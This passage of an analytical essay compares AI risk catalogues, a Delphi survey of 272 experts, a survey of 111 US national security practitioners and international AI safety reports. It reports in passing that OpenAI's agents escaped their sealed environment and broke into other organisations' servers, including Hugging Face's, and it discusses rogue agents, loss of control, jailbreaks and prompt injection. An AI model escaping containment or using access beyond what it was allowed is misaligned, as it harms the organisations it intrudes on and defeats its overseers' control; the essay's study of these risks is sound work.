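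The growth of agent entries in ATLAS and in OWASP are not two independent findings, because Zenity contributed to both. Zenity sells protection for AI agents, as the people who know most about attacks on agents often do. It developed the September 2025 ATLAS techniques with MITRE, and one of its employees helped lead the OWASP revision. The employee discloses this and stresses that the list is vendor-neutral, and the incident data do support OWASP's decision to move excessive agency up the list.

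### Why weapons and loss of control are mostly missing

The catalogues are all for people who build, run or defend AI systems, and most entries describe something that could go wrong in a system those people control. Governments also worry about how AI systems could harm everyone else.

If a terrorist tricks a chatbot into explaining how to grow a pathogen, NIST's taxonomy classifies the trick as a misuse violation and ATLAS classifies it as a jailbreak. Neither has a category for the pathogen, because the defender's job is to repair the safeguard, and the repair is much the same whether the attacker wanted a pathogen or a recipe for methamphetamine. If the terrorist gets the same help from a model with no safeguards, he hasn't attacked an AI system, so the case falls outside NIST's taxonomy. A government official would consider this case at least as serious as the first.

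Loss of control is missing for a different reason. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures without an adversary, and ATLAS catalogues what adversaries do. When OpenAI's agents escaped from their sealed environment, no outside attacker was directing them. The closest match is the tenth and last entry on OWASP's agent list, "rogue agents", which covers agents that act outside their limits because of emergent behaviour or a loss of control.

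OWASP is less strict than NIST about requiring an attacker. Its entry on misinformation doesn't require one, so it would fall outside Lin and colleagues' strict definition of AI security. ATLAS departs from the narrow sense of AI security in a different way, by including phishing with cloned voices, which uses AI to attack people. The entry applies to scams on private individuals as well as companies, so it covers the case of the fraudster who clones a daughter's voice.

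### Joining technical threats to legal costs

Huwyler (2025) says in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* that lawyers and directors find these lists hard to use. An engineer can identify an attack with ATLAS, but a company can't work out from the entry how much money to set aside for it. Huwyler, who teaches compliance and risk management at IE Law School in Madrid, reviewed 47 sources and built a taxonomy meant for engineers as well as lawyers and directors.

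Huwyler's list divides 53 threats into nine domains: misuse, poisoning, privacy, adversarial attacks, biases, unreliable outputs, drift (a model's decline as the world changes), supply chain, and threats to intellectual property. Huwyler links each domain to the kinds of loss it can cause (confidentiality, integrity, availability, legal or reputational). For example, an attack that reconstructs personal data from a model is technically a privacy breach, but the company's losses are a regulator's fine and damage to its reputation. An analyst would then estimate how often each threat occurs and how much it costs, and simulate the total loss. Huwyler also matches domains to controls in ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and to articles of the EU AI Act.

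Huwyler tested the scheme on 133 cases from the AI Incident Database, and all of them fitted. Misuse accounted for 81 (61%) and unreliable outputs for 36 (27%). The test is weak because Huwyler defines misuse as use for "unintended, unethical, or malicious purposes", which would cover almost anything, and because a scheme can cover every case without sorting them well. The counts also contradict the paper's methods section, which names unreliable outputs and biases as the most common failures.

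The domains also overlap. A corrupted ready-made model could be classed as a "tainted open-source model" under poisoning or a "compromised pre-trained model" under supply chain. Copying a model through queries appears under both adversarial attacks and intellectual property. This overlap matters more than usual in a taxonomy used for financial calculations, because two analysts could enter the same event in different domains, or one analyst could count it twice.

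Huwyler's list puts prompt injection under misuse, next to deepfakes and disinformation, whereas NIST treats misuse as only one of four goals that a prompt injection might serve. The list is broader than the security catalogues because it includes bias and plain error, which a company can be fined or sued for. It has no entry for weapons or for AI systems that escape human control, and it measures only the losses of the organisation that runs the system.

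## A survey of 272 AI experts

The AI Risk Repository does not estimate the likelihood or severity of risks, so some of the researchers behind it surveyed experts to produce those estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports the answers of 272 experts, who were asked about the Repository's 24 subdomains between September and November 2025. The survey was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see each other's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. The answers rank the risks against one another. They are much weaker evidence that the 24 categories are the right ones, because the team chose the categories before the survey.

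### The panel and the three rounds

Participants needed either two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI laboratory or a government AI agency, or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. The team emailed people in its own database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached others through professional networks, and opened a public form where people could nominate themselves. It could track responses only to the emails and nominations. Of the 826 people invited in those two ways, 163 (20%) completed the survey, so roughly 100 panellists seem to have come through the networks or the public form.

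The panel came from 37 countries. The paper gives a type of employer for 227 members, of whom 102 worked at universities, 54 at other research organisations, 12 in government and 9 at companies that build the most advanced AI. The project's public page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, says the panel also included staff of the Korean and British AI safety institutes and risk specialists from financial firms. Twelve officials are too few to represent governments, and a separate survey of 111 national security practitioners is better evidence of views in that field.

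In September, panellists rated the risks and could explain their ratings. In October and again in November, the team showed them charts of everyone's answers, anonymous comments and summaries of those comments, and invited them to revise their ratings. Some did, including one who changed their scores for competitive dynamics after reading the other comments and concluding that quite severe harms could start with companies cutting corners on safety. A total of 214 experts (79%) completed all three rounds. Each new form already contained the expert's previous answers, which saved time but also made it easiest to leave them unchanged.

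Panellists rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, except in one question about their main concerns. The number of raters therefore ranges from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

### Five levels of harm

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The scale defines each level for ten areas of harm, three of which appear below. The other seven are infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, human rights and privacy.

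| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
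| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global collapse of democracy, or authoritarian rule that cannot be undone |

Six experts who tested the survey found its original financial threshold for a catastrophe, $10 billion, too low, since some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The team raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level. One panellist asked where such a loss should go.

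The team calculated a risk's mean severity by multiplying each severity level's number by its probability and adding the results. Risks with the same mean can therefore have very different chances of catastrophe. Suppose an expert thinks that fraud has a 50% chance of doing substantial harm and a 50% chance of doing severe harm, and that a new weapon has a 20% chance of doing catastrophic harm, 30% severe, 30% substantial and 20% minor. Both have a mean of 3.5, although the expert sees no chance of catastrophe from fraud.

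Experts gave probabilities under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they are doing but add no measures aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the descriptions short to avoid steering the answers, but acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. One panellist objected to the word "cost-effective", arguing that nobody limits spending on nuclear safety in this way.

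### Eighteen risks at 10% or more

Under business as usual, the experts' average probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table lists the five risks with the highest mean severity. The intervals are for the average probability of catastrophe, not the severity scores, and show roughly how much that average might change with a different group of similar experts.

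| Risk | Panellists claiming expertise | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% confidence interval | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
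| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The order of these five means very little. The first three are tied to two decimal places, and only 0.05 of a point separates the first from the fifth. By comparison, mitigation lowered even the least affected risk by 0.36 of a point. The intervals for catastrophe also overlap so much that a true figure of 17% or 18% would fit all five risks. A different group rated each risk, so a small gap may reflect who claimed expertise in which risk.

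Ranking by the chance of catastrophe gives a different order, with weapons and cyberattacks second and competitive dynamics fourth. False information falls further behind, because experts gave it more weight at the middle levels of harm and less at the highest.

Pragmatic mitigations lowered the expected severity of every risk, but five still had a chance of catastrophe above 10%, and none fell below 5%. The chance was 12% for dangerous capabilities, for weapons and cyberattacks, and for environmental harm, and 11% for power centralisation and for inequality and unemployment. The figure for environmental harm comes from the smallest group of raters. Competitive dynamics fell by ten points to 7%, and AI systems that pursue their own goals fell by eight points to 9%. Experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, or that work on them has already begun. High estimates also have more room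 to fall, and Saeri and colleagues say their design cannot separate these explanations.

The authors warn against combining the figures for individual risks into an overall probability of catastrophe, because they did not ask about the joint probability and catastrophes are likely to be correlated. In a press release, MIT Sloan gives the further reason that the categories overlap. If 18 independent risks each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85%.

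### Where the experts did not converge

A Delphi study is meant to distinguish real agreement from real disagreement, and this one found plenty of both. The team counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median, the middle answer when all are put in order. It applied this test to five-point ratings of how vulnerable different groups are to each risk and how responsible they are for dealing with it.

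The survey did not apply the test to severity because the test was meant for single answers, and experts rated severity by spreading probability over five levels. The severity ranking therefore averages opinions that may differ widely. Experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misaligned AI, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation.

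Panellists reached consensus in 81% of cases where the median rating of a group's vulnerability to a risk was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% of cases where it was "moderately vulnerable". They generally rated AI users and the public as the most vulnerable groups, and companies that supply computing power and data as the least vulnerable.

The consensus rule may explain some of that gap. The paper's methods section also requires more than 60% of experts to choose the median itself, although a supplement gives the threshold as 50% and the figure captions omit the condition. If 35 of 100 experts answer "minimally", 30 "moderately" and 35 "highly", everyone is within one point of the median, "moderately", but only 30% chose it, so there is no consensus. The extra condition is easier to meet at the top of the scale, because a median of "extremely" means that about half the experts gave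 that answer.

Experts mostly gave high responsibility ratings to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues think that disagreement about vulnerability is largely factual, so better evidence could settle it, while disagreement about responsibility is largely about values. One panellist rated governments "minimally responsible" for AI fraud, arguing that a judge is not responsible for the crimes that come before the court, and more evidence about fraud would not change that argument.

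The experts also disagreed about which risks worried them most. All 272 saw the full list and could choose up to three. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, at 26.8%, followed by power centralisation at 23.5%, large-scale disinformation and influence at 22.1%, and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality, both at 21.6%. These shares are well above the roughly 12.5% each risk would have received if everyone had chosen three at random, but none is close to a majority.

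The concerns do not match the severity ranking either. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth among concerns but 20th for severity, while competitive dynamics and false information were in the top five for severity but not for concern. The authors suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may be more salient, or that people care about things the severity scale does not measure. The respondents also differed, since specialists rated severity and the whole panel chose concerns.

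### One danger in two categories

"Dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks" are both among the top five risks on severity and on concern. Saeri and colleagues admit that the two overlap. They classify a harm as "weapons and cyberattacks" if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and as "dangerous capabilities" if it could result from misuse, misaligned AI or an accident. Saeri's co-author Peter Slattery describes dangerous capabilities as the broader category in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. He includes persuasion, surveillance and deepfakes, as well as help with chemical or biological weapons.

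An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits both categories, as the authors acknowledge. Panellists also did not always follow the rule. One justified a rating for dangerous capabilities by citing AI-enhanced drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine, but soldiers who use drones are using AI as a weapon. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the categories are mutually exclusive. One supplement says they were designed to be, and that experts needed to rate clearly distinct risks, but a footnote says the Repository's coders picked the most relevant category for each risk and did not treat the categories as exclusive.

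Because the two categories overlap, the severity ranking can count one danger twice. An expert who fears AI-designed pathogens may score both categories higher, and both then place in the top five. If the team had merged them, another risk would have entered the top five.

For concerns, the overlap can instead divide responses about the same danger between two categories. Someone worried about pathogens might choose weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, or both. The share of the panel that chose at least one could be as low as 26.8%, if everyone who chose dangerous capabilities also chose weapons and cyberattacks, or as high as 48.4%, if nobody chose both. The published percentages do not show how many chose both, but the team has released its data, so another researcher could check.

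Competitive dynamics causes a different kind of double counting. In Burnham's article, Slattery calls it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". If a company rushes out an unsafe model and a terrorist uses it to make a pathogen, the deaths could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. Panellists did not handle such cases consistently. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to other harms, such as secretly developed weapons that threaten people far from the battlefield. Another gave lack of transparency a low rating because they thought its harms belonged under the risks it leads to. The two experts' ratings could therefore be very different even if they expected the same events.

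### Agreement on ranks is not agreement on categories

Even if all 272 experts had named weapons and cyberattacks as the gravest risk, that would not show that the two belong in one category. Saeri and colleagues note that the category covers everything from a state's autonomous weapons programme to one person misusing an ordinary AI tool. A cybersecurity specialist worried about power grids and a biologist worried about pathogens could both choose it without having any concern in common. Treating their votes as agreement would be the jingle fallacy, which is assuming that things are the same because they share a name.

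A Delphi study can test categories if the panel creates them. According to *Determining electrocardiography training priorities for medical students using a modified Delphi method*, the classical version starts with open questions, and the organisers turn the answers into a list for later rounds. In a modified Delphi, the organisers supply the list at the start but can still ask participants for additions. Saeri and colleagues used a ready-made list, and their paper describes no question asking panellists to add, merge or divide categories.

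There are good reasons to start with a list. *An Exploration and Confirmation of the Factors Influencing Adoption*, a study of fitness trackers, mentions a better first-round response and a firm basis in earlier work. *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting consensus methods, says that no method is the gold standard but that researchers should explain any changes to an established one.

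The team chose the Repository's scheme, which it considered the most comprehensive available. It rejected the categories of NIST and the EU AI Act as narrower, tied to particular regulations, or at an unsuitable level of detail. Dividing the categories further would also have overloaded the panel, because each expert already had to fill in two probability distributions and 28 other ratings for every risk, covering seven kinds of actor and 14 industries.

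This is a good argument against a list of 50 risks, but not against asking panellists whether the 24 made sense. One open question in the first round would have taken them a few minutes.

The written comments suggest that some would have used it. One panellist described multi-agent risks as "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk in their own right. Experts had the most trouble with AI welfare, because none of the ten areas of harm covers harm to AI systems and they could not tell whether to rate harm to the systems or to people. The comments show that the category's low ratings partly reflected this badly fitting question. The team left the category out of its main figures and warned readers not to take the ratings as a sign that experts think it unimportant.

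The survey provides some evidence that the categories belong on the list, since at least 34 people claimed expertise in each category and were willing to rate it. But it is weak support for the boundaries between categories, and it is not independent of the Repository. Saeri and Slattery worked on both projects, so treating the survey and the Repository as separate support for the same 24 categories counts one team's choice twice.

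### Who answered

The team recorded a region for only 211 of the 272 experts. Of these, 91 were in North America and 76 in Europe, together 79%. Asia had 17, Latin America and the Caribbean 3, and Africa 2. Even if the other 61 experts all came from elsewhere, Europe and North America would still account for 61% of the panel. The paper reports 37 countries, but many of these can have supplied only one or two people. Saeri and colleagues say they tried to recruit widely, concede that the panel does not perfectly represent the world's experts, and suggest giving more weight to under-represented groups in later surveys. Reweighting helps little when a group has two members, and the paper does not break down its ratings by region. The survey is therefore poor evidence on whether Chinese or African experts would rank the risks in the same way.

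Self-selection probably pushed the estimates up. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than colleagues who don't, and participants rated only the risks they knew best, which may also be the ones they fear most. The authors acknowledge both problems and add that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

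The researchers defend their panel by arguing that telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. They also say their figures are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms, a loose standard that 2% and 20% would meet. The platform question they cite also has different thresholds, 1,000 deaths or a loss of $200 billion. Forecasting tournaments gave much lower figures, 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but they defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, so the comparison does not show which group is better calibrated.

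The answers are also from late 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' servers in 2026. Experts asked now might give more weight to AI systems that act against their makers' wishes.

### What the catastrophe figures cover

The 21% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities covers top-level harm in any of ten areas. The paper does not separate them, so the figure is not the chance of a million deaths. The financial threshold is by far the easiest to reach. One panellist calculated that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost their jobs for one year, the loss would count as catastrophic, even if society as a whole was flourishing.

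Other panellists treated $20 billion a year as the catastrophic threshold, apparently because five such years add up to $100 billion. One of them wrote that AI financial scams had already passed this threshold, and another thought the same of cyberattacks that involve AI. A panellist who rated unequal performance across groups asked whether to count all the harm or only the extra harm compared with a world without AI. Counting all cybercrime that involves an AI tool will give a far higher probability than counting only the crimes that AI made possible.

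Saeri and colleagues concede most of this. They say experts may have had one kind of harm in mind and neglected the rest, and that the areas may not be equivalent, since irreversible authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They reply that comparing 24 very different risks requires a single scale, that they adapted the best ones they could find, and that a better one would need its own Delphi study. They also describe 10% as a reference level, not an objective threshold, and warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it.

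The paper's conclusions are bolder than these caveats suggest. It argues that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. It cites two such frameworks, one of them for dam safety. Dam safety is mainly about preventing one kind of disaster, whereas an expert on this panel might have been thinking of deaths, fraud or the end of privacy.

Summaries of the study lost more of the detail. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that experts saw about a 20% chance within five years of AI acquiring the means to build dangerous weapons, or doing harm that "could kill millions", but the study has no separate estimate for deaths. University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) calls AI a "severe threat" to national security, finance and information technology. Experts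 rated these among the most vulnerable sectors, but they were judging how exposed each sector was, not how likely it was to suffer harm at the study's "severe" level.

Narrower questions are easier to interpret. In May and June 2026, Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked experts and superforecasters about an AI-driven event that kills at least a stated number of people. Both groups thought a major AI-driven harm event more likely than not by 2050. That horizon is 20 years longer than the Delphi's, so the two sets of figures cannot confirm or refute each other, but in principle the forecasts could be checked against a count of deaths.

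## A survey of 111 national security practitioners

The Delphi panel included few government officials. A survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, draws on people much closer to security decisions, at least in the United States. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports how 111 practitioners answered about 70 questions between 30 April and 15 July 2026. IST received money for the project from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI. The survey's categories follow the work of a security establishment (warfare, intelligence, cyber defence, weapons of mass destruction) rather than types of harm.

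### The respondents and the questions

Of the 111 respondents, 87% serve or have served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Among those, 47% have worked in the Department of Defense, 36% in the State Department, 33% in the Executive Office of the President and 21% in intelligence agencies. The group includes former under secretaries and retired generals. The areas of expertise respondents named include technology or technology policy (55%), defence (35%), diplomacy (28%), cybersecurity (16%), intelligence (16%), and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks (15%).

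IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. Most respondents received $150 for completing the survey online, and 16 answered in interviews. The questions on general threats, forecasts, warfare and policy went to everyone. Sections on particular fields were optional. The cybersecurity and nuclear weapons sections each had 42 respondents, and the section on chemical and biological weapons had 25.

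Most questions asked respondents to choose one or more answers from a fixed list. Others asked them to rank their top three, rate items on a scale, divide 100 points of funding among technologies, or forecast a year or a probability. Respondents could also write comments. Everyone saw the options in the same order, which may have helped those near the top, according to the paper.

### The threats they ranked highest

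When asked for the top three AI threats to US national security, 72% of respondents included adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came second at 51%. Security vulnerabilities in AI systems and "humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems" tied at 39%.

The option "adversarial misuse" groups biological weapons with cyberattacks, and terrorists with foreign governments. The word "adversarial" can also mislead, since NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning covers attacks on AI systems, while a defence official's adversary is usually a rival state. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues follow the result with a discussion of the fear that rivals' AI could erode American technological superiority, which could happen without any misuse.

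The other parts of the survey had their own lists.

| Part of the survey | Respondents | Leading concern | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military use of AI | Up to 111 | AI speeds up decisions beyond what human commanders can control | 62% put it in their top three |
| Information and intelligence | Up to 111 | AI runs influence campaigns faster than anyone can counter them | 60% put it in their top three |
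| Cybersecurity | 42 | AI finds software flaws and turns them into weapons | 52% called the risk critical |
| Nuclear weapons | 42 | AI gives wrong or ambiguous recommendations; people under time pressure trust AI too much | 62% for each in the top three |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 25 | AI makes biological research easier to misuse | 64% were very or extremely concerned |

The leading military and nuclear concerns could arise without an attacker. In written comments on nuclear weapons, respondents most feared that a false warning would lead to an unintended launch. A category such as "nuclear" therefore includes both malicious use and malfunction, which are separate categories in lists sorted by cause.

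### Whether people would lose control, and notice in time

All respondents could also estimate the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median was 33%, and 87% put it at 10% or higher. But there was little agreement, with the middle half of the answers ranging from 15% to 75%.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) made this sound more alarming in its publicity. Its press release for the survey, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), reported that "33% expected that scenario to occur within 10 years". But 33% was the median probability respondents gave, not the share who expected the scenario, and at least half of them thought it less likely than not. Lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili went further at the launch event and called respondents "very confident" that it would happen, according to Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and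 Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

According to the report's foreword, practitioners cannot agree on whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered. But the closest survey question was about reliable warning signs before an "AGI-like" system, meaning one with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Of the practitioners, 39% were confident that there would be signs and 39% were sceptical, with only 5% very confident. These are different questions, because a government might see such a system coming and still not notice when its officials could no longer overrule it.

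In written comments, some respondents described loss of control as a slow loss of oversight, in which organisations hand work to AI, remove the human backups and forget how to do the job. Others pointed to systems with badly specified goals that behave in unexpected ways. A few thought loss of control improbable, or argued that systems without a will of their own would stay manageable. The Repository puts the slow version under people's loss of control over their own decisions (5.2) and the version with badly specified goals under AI pursuing its own goals (7.1). The survey option "gradually ceding agency", which 39% chose, covers only the slow version.

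The cybersecurity respondents considered an AI system that exceeds its intended scope in cyberspace. None was highly confident that its operators could regain control, 28% were somewhat confident, and 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible. Another 48% thought it would depend entirely on how people had built and deployed the system. Several respondents added that the government had no procedure for acting on a warning sign even if one appeared.

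The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed the best-known case, the break-in by its agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tkeshelashvili said in the press release that she was sure such incidents would have influenced the results.

### The 61% who find the risk too high

The survey's most quoted result combines two questions. In the first, 26% of respondents put the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 at 10% or more. The second asked how high a probability of catastrophe society should accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of AI leadership. In response, 35% set the limit below 1%, 26% set it at 5% or higher, and 24% were too uncertain to set one.

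Only 56 people gave concrete answers for both the level of risk and the limit they find acceptable. Of these, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 16% in the same range, and 39% in a lower one. The first two groups make up the 61% who place the risk "at or above" what they find acceptable.

That is about 34 people, or 31% of all respondents, yet the press release attributes the view to "a majority of national security experts". The answers from the 16% are also ambiguous because respondents chose ranges. Someone who picked "1% to under 5%" for both the risk they expect and the risk they would accept might expect 2% and accept 4%. One of the report's chart titles wrongly says that most experts put the risk above their own limit, when 45% clearly did.

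The question covered any catastrophe caused by AI, so a respondent could have been thinking of a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen. The result is therefore not specific to loss of control, although Tkeshelashvili described it at the launch as a finding about loss of control.

### Support for oversight and regulation

Among the 42 people who chose to answer the cybersecurity section, 85% wanted oversight in place before AI systems reach advanced capabilities, and 93% favoured some form of regulatory standard. These figures don't describe all 111 practitioners surveyed.

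The 85% refers to offensive cyber capabilities, several of which the same respondents thought AI agents already had. If so, oversight can no longer come before those capabilities. For example, 92% believed that agents could already discover software vulnerabilities on their own.

The 93% is the sum of three answers to a question about the most effective way to regulate AI cyber risks. Of the respondents, 36% chose a combination of federal baselines and sector-specific rules, 31% chose sector-specific standards, and 26% chose mandatory federal requirements across all sectors. The press release describes all three as support for "mandatory regulations", although only the last option is explicitly mandatory in the report. Cybersecurity Dive reported the same numbers as a split over how to regulate. Both readings are fair, since nearly everyone in this small group thought some standard would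 work best, but no single approach had a majority.

The full group was more divided over how to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, with 38% wanting a balance, 32% leaning towards safety and 29% towards speed. It agreed much more on specific limits. Almost all (96%) wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, 89% opposed letting AI control nuclear command systems autonomously, and 61% supported arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons.

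### What practitioners add and leave out

Many of the practitioners' main concerns don't fit into any single one of the Repository's 24 subdomains. If an AI system mistakes a satellite image for a missile launch and an officer believes it, the case fits under lack of robustness and too much trust in AI, but no subdomain identifies it as nuclear. The IST survey directly covers escalation between the United States and China, which 54% expected AI to make more likely. It also covers fabricated intelligence that misleads leaders and the lack of international norms for military AI, which was the highest-rated diplomatic concern.

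These categories are useful to a government because each roughly matches an organisation that could take charge of it. They are less useful for finding causes, since a single problem such as poor cybersecurity can contribute to risks in most of them. One respondent called poor cybersecurity a weakness that "will enable many of these other risks", including the theft of model weights and loss of control.

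None of the threats that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues discuss concerns discrimination, environmental damage or the welfare of AI systems. Centralisation of power, the second most common concern in the Delphi study, is also nearly absent. The closest item is mass surveillance. Of the uses of AI that respondents could propose putting off limits, mass surveillance was the least popular choice, at 52%.

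Much of this difference comes from the questions. IST asked about threats to US national security, whereas Saeri and colleagues asked which AI risks concerned experts most over five years. An AI researcher who answered IST's question would probably leave out discrimination too. Officials may also think first of foreign threats when asked about their country's security, and so be less likely to name their own government's use of AI.

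The answer options also affect the percentages. In the IST survey, 72% chose adversarial misuse, while the Delphi experts' top concern, weapons and cyberattacks, drew only 26.8%. Respondents in both could pick three risks, but the Delphi list had 24 narrower ones. Experts worried about AI-designed pathogens could have split between two of them, whereas IST's broad option would have covered them all. The gap therefore doesn't show that officials worry about misuse nearly three times as much as researchers do. Both groups do seem to rank misuse for weapons and cyberattacks at the top, with disinformation not far behind.

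Ranking questions can also obscure a widely shared concern. In IST's survey, 87% of respondents thought that AI can infer sensitive information from public sources, but only 6% ranked this among their top three threats. IST suggests that the mismatch may reflect a lack of technical expertise. A simpler explanation is that respondents could choose only three threats and considered others worse.

Open questions let respondents supply the categories themselves. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers "What worries you most about AI?" and sorted the answers by hand. Responsible AI UK's article on the results, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concludes that researchers are not especially concerned about it. People may give a probability of extinction when a survey asks for one, even if they would not have raised the subject themselves.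 Respondents to IST's survey also wrote comments with ideas that its rankings did not capture well. One respondent thought the decisive contest might be over whose models become the default for governments and armies in third countries. The Repository has no subdomain for that either.

### The sample and the funder

Every respondent was based in the United States, so the survey cannot show whether officials elsewhere use the same categories. The sample isn't representative of American officials either, because IST recruited people it knew or whom participants recommended, and 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important issue. According to the foreword, the sample size was meant to prevent bias in either direction, but inviting more people from the same networks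 would not do that.

The optional sections are also small. Even if the sample were random, a result of about 50% would have a margin of error of roughly 9 percentage points for all 111 people, 15 for the 42 in the cybersecurity section, and 20 for the 25 in the section on chemical and biological weapons. In that last section, 13 people (52%) think AI favours attackers over defenders.

The Future of Life Institute has a clear position on the survey's subject. In 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most advanced AI systems. In *Trump's Support for an AI Kill Switch* (2026), it says it believes nobody should build highly superhuman AI. According to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*, critics in Silicon Valley and the White House accuse the institute of "doomerism" that would help China.

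The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) says that its funders do not determine its conclusions, and two of the report's four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies predictions. Influence is more likely in the choice of survey questions. *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025), published six months before the first answers, already listed a catastrophic loss of control, thresholds for superintelligence and policymakers' appetite for risk as the project's subjects. Every respondent then received questions on these, while biological weapons, part of the top-ranked threat, had their own questions only in an optional section. Loss of control is therefore prominent in the report partly because the survey's designers chose to ask about it. Some respondents rejected the terms "general intelligence" and "superintelligence" altogether, and one wrote that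 they were not "useful constructs to inform policy".

Some answers were also inconvenient for the funder. Most respondents put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within 50 years below 1%. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* states that more than half of AI experts see a one in ten chance of extinction from AI.

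## International scientific reports

Both surveys drew mostly on experts in rich Western countries. Two groups of scientists with members from every region also review AI risks for governments. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the team that writes the International AI Safety Report, a yearly review of research. He also co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body whose 40 members published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Neither group votes on or ranks risks. Their categories depend on what governments asked them to cover and what the writers could agree to publish.

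### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, countries at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, England, agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI. An interim version came out in May 2024. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025 with contributions from 96 experts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second in February 2026 with more than 100 contributors. Both editions cover general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks, and neither recommends policies. Bengio explained in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) that AI changes too fast for one publication a year, so the team also issues shorter updates. The first, in October 2025, covered models that reason step by step and their implications for biological risks, cyber security and human oversight.

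A team of more than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Specialists commented on early drafts, and a combined draft then went to an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations, to senior researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and to representatives of companies and civil society. The writers considered the comments but had full discretion over the content, and Bengio had final responsibility, so no reviewer could insist on adding or removing a risk.

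The writers have some ties to the interests they write about. The British government's AI Security Institute supplies part of the secretariat, and the company reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the text assesses. Bengio wrote in 2025 that the British government had agreed to the scientists' complete independence. The published editions omit the reviewers' comments, so readers cannot see which ones changed the text.

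### What a government's nomination means

For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominated members of the Expert Advisory Panel, who gave "technical feedback only". A nomination shows that a government wanted someone to see the draft, but not that the government or its nominee agrees with the result. According to the disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any writer or adviser, or any supporting government. China's nomination is therefore not evidence that its government regards loss of control as a serious risk.

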